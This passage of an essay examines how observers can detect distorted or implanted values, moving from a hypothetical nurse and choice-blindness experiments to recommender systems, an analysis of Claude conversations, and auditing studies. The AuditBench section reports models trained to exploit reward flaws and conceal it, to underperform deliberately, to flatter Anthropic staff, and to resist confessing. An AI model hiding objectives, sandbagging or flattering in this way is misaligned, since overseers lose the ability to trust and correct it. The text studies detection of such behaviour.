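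Habermas argued that communication contains its own standard. People who try to convince one another assume that agreement should depend on the better argument, with everyone free to speak and nobody under threat. An observer could come closer to these conditions by asking the nurses about leave when the manager is away and nobody's shifts are at risk. This might reveal nurses who were only pretending to agree. It would not help much with Ana, who by now sincerely believes what she says.

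In Ana's case, the observer needs evidence from outside the ward, such as how the nurses talked about leave before the manager came, or how nurses at other hospitals talk about it now. Habermas is right that the nurses may never produce this evidence by talking among themselves. But once the observer has it, he can show it to Ana and ask what she thinks, as Gadamer would want. The two philosophers differ most over what to conclude if the evidence doesn't change her mind. A critic with a theory can treat this as another sign of manipulation, but then nothing she said could count against his theory.

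### Whether sharing the value helps

A colleague who has heard the same announcements and now also thinks taking leave is selfish shares Ana's value in the full sense. She can probably tell better than an outsider which nurses Ana would condemn. But she is poorly placed to notice a distortion, because she thinks Ana has simply learned what loyalty requires. If she interprets Ana charitably, as Davidson recommends, their agreement will look like evidence that they are both right.

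An observer who doesn't share a person's values can make the opposite mistake and see manipulation where there is none. For example, a nun in an enclosed order may have grown up in a devout family, never go on holiday and have promised to obey her superior. Someone who sees no point in prayer could easily describe her life as indoctrination followed by narrow options. But she may have thought about other lives more carefully than he has thought about his own. Not sharing her values helps him notice the pressures on her, but makes it harder for him to see what she would find worthwhile without those pressures.

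A former colleague who once shared Ana's value and later gave it up has some of both advantages. She remembers why staying at work felt right and knows what made her doubt it. But she may assume too quickly that Ana's story is the same as hers. Someone who never held the value could gain some of the same understanding by simulating it, if he also investigated how it developed and who benefited from it.

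Any observer of Ana's case needs a standard for acceptable influence. That standard is itself a value, but a different one from Ana's devotion to her patients. Two observers who disagree about how hard nurses should work can agree that nobody should humiliate nurses into working hard.

The observer could try to take this standard from Ana instead of supplying his own. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Most would accept learning and reject manipulation, for example. An observer can infer these preferences as he infers any others, without adopting them. Suppose he finds a letter Ana wrote before the new manager arrived, saying she never wanted to become afraid to rest. If she still agrees with the letter when she rereads it, he has good evidence that the manager distorted her values. But if she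 says she was lazy when she wrote it, he has to decide whether the manager changed that judgement too.

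## How well tests detect distorted or implanted values

An observer who thinks the manager changed Ana's values can't check whether that is true. When researchers do the influencing themselves, they know which subjects were influenced, so they can count how often a test detects a real influence and how often it reports one that wasn't there.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Counting what they said in an interview afterwards raised the figure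 to no more than 26 per cent. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the swapped photograph, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as a smile when they were holding a picture of someone solemn. Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident in both cases. An observer therefore can't tell from how well Ana explains her choice whether someone has tampered with it.

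People may easily give up a preference about which of two strangers is better looking, since few care much about it. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a similar trick with politics during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Volunteers said how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left from the right. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly covered their answers with a set that favoured the coalition they opposed.

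These participants each explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22 per cent of them, though nearly half of the participants corrected none. People who said they were certain of their political views were no better at noticing the changes. After the corrections, the participants' overall scores still put 92 per cent of them in the opposite political camp, and all of those people accepted the score as their own.

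Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the altered score on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 millimetres among 47 people whose answers were unaltered. One in ten switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other. Hall and colleagues also report that 48 per cent were open to changing sides, but that figure includes people who were undecided from the start.

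Other experiments suggest that it is easier to get people to defend a position than to change what they want. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues altered people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump before the 2016 US election so that the ratings looked more moderate. Participants corrected only 12 per cent of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94 per cent justified their new, moderate overall score, but their opinions of the two candidates' competence did not change.

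Even where people's intentions changed, their values may not have changed. A Swedish voter could still care about the sick and change only her view of which coalition would look after them. Three years of shaming is also a very different influence from a few minutes with a false questionnaire.

### Noticing without saying so

Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers run the experiment. In an online version of the American study, participants corrected 41 per cent of the altered ratings. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people noticed 40.5 per cent of 264 changes to their own ratings, such as a change from "sympathetic" to "less sympathetic".

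*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that people notice far more than they report. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong photograph in eight of 30 trials. They mentioned the mistake at the time in 56 per cent of those trials. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs, they identified 84 per cent of those pairs and wrongly picked about 3 per cent of the others.

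Ten participants had never mentioned a swap, but they identified as many pairs as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the photograph they were shown. Participants' pupils also widened more after a swapped photograph than after a correct one, even when they didn't mention the swap.

Before explaining the swaps, the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special, and 30 of the 41 people mentioned the swaps. This is good evidence that many participants knew something was wrong. The later memory test doesn't prove that they noticed each swap when it happened, because they might have worked some out once they knew what to look for. The experiment is weaker evidence about the Swedish voters, who had no computer to blame and said they were surprised when they learned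 of the trick. Rieznik and colleagues found an intermediate case, in which people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't detect the change.

An observer who relies on asking Ana should therefore ask more than why she declines leave. She may respond to that question by defending the refusal, as the participants defended the wrong photograph. He could ask whether she would have given the same answer before the manager came, and show her what she wrote then. He should also make clear that she may object. Like the nine silent participants, she may have noticed the pressure and assumed it was how things worked there.

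### Estimating what a recommender does to its users

A recommender system, such as the program that chooses videos for a feed, can change what people want to watch. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether an observer could use records of what people had seen and chosen to predict the changes a new system would cause, before anyone used it.

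The users were simulated, so their true preferences were known. Each user's tastes were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually came to prefer what they expected to be offered. They also chose more predictably when their tastes lay near certain other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes toward them.

The observer was a neural network trained on 7,500 records, each covering ten choices made under other recommenders. It was never given the users' preferences, so it inferred them from the choices by assuming a version of the Boltzmann model. Its inferences were almost as accurate as those of an exact calculation that was given the true model of how the simulated users' tastes changed. The network could also simulate how those tastes would develop under a recommender absent from its records.

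Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's choices against three sets of preferences to decide which changes deserved concern: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They used the last set to approximate having no recommender. The table gives the true scores, calculated from the simulated users' actual preferences.

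| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks engagement now | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Seeks engagement over time | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Seeks a high total over time | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The second recommender scores highest on engagement, but the other two scores show that it did so by making users want things they would not otherwise have wanted.

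The neural network ranked the second and third recommenders correctly, but it estimated their totals at 8.9 and 14.9, a difference of 6.0 when the real difference was 9.8. An observer who relied on these estimates would have known which system to worry about but would have underestimated the harm.

The method penalises any change that differs from the ones the researchers listed as safe, and they accept that this will cause some false alarms. They also set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real people's tastes depend on much more than what they expect to see next. The results show that the calculation can work when its assumptions about people are roughly right, but they don't include a detection rate for real users.

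### Moral verdicts from an assistant

*Who's in Charge?* looks for distortion in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Some of its researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, that potential meant that a user was handing moral judgements over to the assistant.

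Another version of Claude rated each conversation's potential to distort value judgements on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask whether she is a good person, and in a severe one, she might say she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance. The researchers examined 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe. In many, the user asked "am I wrong?" and the assistant gave a firm verdict on a partner or relative, which the user seemed to accept. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of all conversations.

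These figures count opportunities for distortion, but the researchers also looked for signs that it had happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in about 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no cases of distorted value judgements.

That zero is very weak evidence because the researchers counted a case only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation. A person whose values have changed may, like Ana, have nothing to regret, so the test is most likely to miss the cases where influence was most successful.

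The researchers compared the ratings with those of human readers on a four-step scale, and over 95 per cent were within one step. That standard is generous, since it accepts "moderate" for a conversation that a person rated "mild". An earlier screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that deserved attention. There were clear false alarms, such as when a test for users who treated the assistant as an authority picked out users who ordered it to call them "Master". The human readers saw only the conversations, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a rating was right about someone's values.

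Asking users whether they were satisfied could make detection worse. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

### Finding a behaviour that someone trained into a model

Researchers can implant a behaviour in a language model and keep a complete record of how they did it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers earned rewards, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective. In another such test, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

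Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They gave it 56 targets, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these resemble values, such as concern for animals or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The researchers had trained the targets not to admit to their behaviours, so asking them directly rarely worked.

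The auditor questioned each target and then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool gave the target many pieces of text to continue outside the usual chat format, which could bring out material from the target's training.

With a related tool, the auditor had the target write the user's side of a conversation. One target gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation. With the tool, the target wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples had contained such users. The auditor then tested how the target treated staff from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits. This is like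 learning about Ana's values from what people on her ward used to say to her.

Tools that examined or altered the target's internal activity helped less than the text-continuation tool. On the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on average, while the text-continuation tool raised it to 87 per cent. The hardest targets had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. The auditor identified their behaviours only 22 per cent of the time on average, and no tool added more than about two percentage points to what it achieved through conversation.

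The auditor sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. Summaries of one target's conversations explicitly described its growing cheerfulness, but the auditor mistook this for flattery. In other audits, researchers altered a target's internal activity to make it more honest, and it reported faults it didn't have. The auditor pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22 per cent.

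The success rates also don't count false alarms. The auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every target had an implanted behaviour, so it never had to recognise a target without one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise in other ways. But a more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools.

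### Recovering the reward behind a model's training

A more direct approach is to use IRL to infer what the training rewarded. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) checks this inference against a known reward. It trains a language model using a reward model that scores how toxic a comment is, applies IRL to the trained model's output, and compares the inferred reward with the original.

*IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after training. It assumes that training makes each response more or less likely according to its reward:

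π_after(y | x) = π_before(y | x) exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, R is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and the model gives either a flattering reply or a frank one. It flatters 10 per cent of the time before training and 40 per cent afterwards. Flattery has become 4 times as likely and frankness two-thirds as likely, so the reward for flattery is higher than the reward for frankness by log(4 ÷ 0.667), or about 1.8.

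A language model has far too many possible responses to calculate this for each one. *IR³* instead trains a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set in which all the others come from the earlier model. The probability it gives to response i is

exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

Given one reply of each kind, the probability that the flattering one came from the trained model is 4 / (4 + 0.667), or about 86 per cent. Z(x) cancels because both replies answer the same prompt.

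This method suits the question about Ana because it looks for what changed, not just what she wants now. But it needs a record of her choices from before the manager arrived. Several rewards can also produce the same behaviour, which is the usual weakness of IRL and one that *IR³* acknowledges. The flattering model's training might have rewarded praise itself, or whatever kept users happy. Even the correct reward describes what the trainers encouraged, which may differ from what the model came to pursue. The manager rewarded nurses for not taking leave, but Ana might have learned to care about not burdening her colleagues.

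### Hits and false alarms

The table lists the main detection rates. They come from different tasks, so a higher rate doesn't by itself mean a better method. The last three rows cover the same group of models, the ones that were easiest to audit.

| What researchers had changed | Evidence | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of face (Johansson and colleagues) | What people said at the time | 13% | 87% | No figure |
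| Political answers (Hall and colleagues) | What people said at the time | 22% | 78% | No figure |
| Choice of photograph (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*) | Memory, after learning of the swaps | 84% | 16% | 3% |
| Model's behaviour (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Conversation | 40% | 60% | Not counted |
| Model's behaviour (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Text continued outside a chat | 87% | 13% | Not counted |
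| Model's behaviour (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Internal activity, average of five tools | 47% | 53% | Not counted |

The two most successful tests used evidence from the past. The participants compared what the computer had shown them with what they remembered choosing, and the text-continuation tool revealed traces of training. The recommender study and *IR³* also rely on comparing the target's behavior with how it would have behaved, or used to behave, without the influence.

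The missing false alarm rates matter most where distortion is rare. In the photograph experiment, 90 per cent of the pairs that participants picked out were correct, partly because researchers had swapped eight trials in 30. Suppose a test with the same accuracy searched 10,000 conversations with an assistant, ten of which had distorted someone's values. It would find about eight of the ten and wrongly flag about 330 others, so about one flag in 40 would be right.

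### Observers who share the target's values

None of these tests compared observers who share the target's values with observers who don't. Strandberg and colleagues found that Clinton supporters and Trump supporters accepted altered answers at nearly the same rate, but the supporters were the people being influenced, not observers trying to detect the influence. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the auditor's tools and kept the auditor the same.

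In *Who's in Charge?*, one version of Claude rated other versions' conversations. If the versions have similar moral leanings, the rater might see a firm verdict on someone's husband as good sense. The comparison with human readers would reveal this only if the readers had different leanings.

Researchers could run the missing comparison with political choice blindness, by secretly altering half of the answers that left-wing and right-wing voters give and recording the voters as they explain them. Left-wing and right-wing judges would then listen to the recordings and say which answers they thought were altered. If sharing a value makes an observer less suspicious, right-wing judges should miss more cases of left-wing voters defending right-wing answers. They might also raise more false alarms about left-wing voters defending their real views. The researchers would have to count both kinds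 of error, because a judge could catch every altered left-wing answer by calling all left-wing answers altered.
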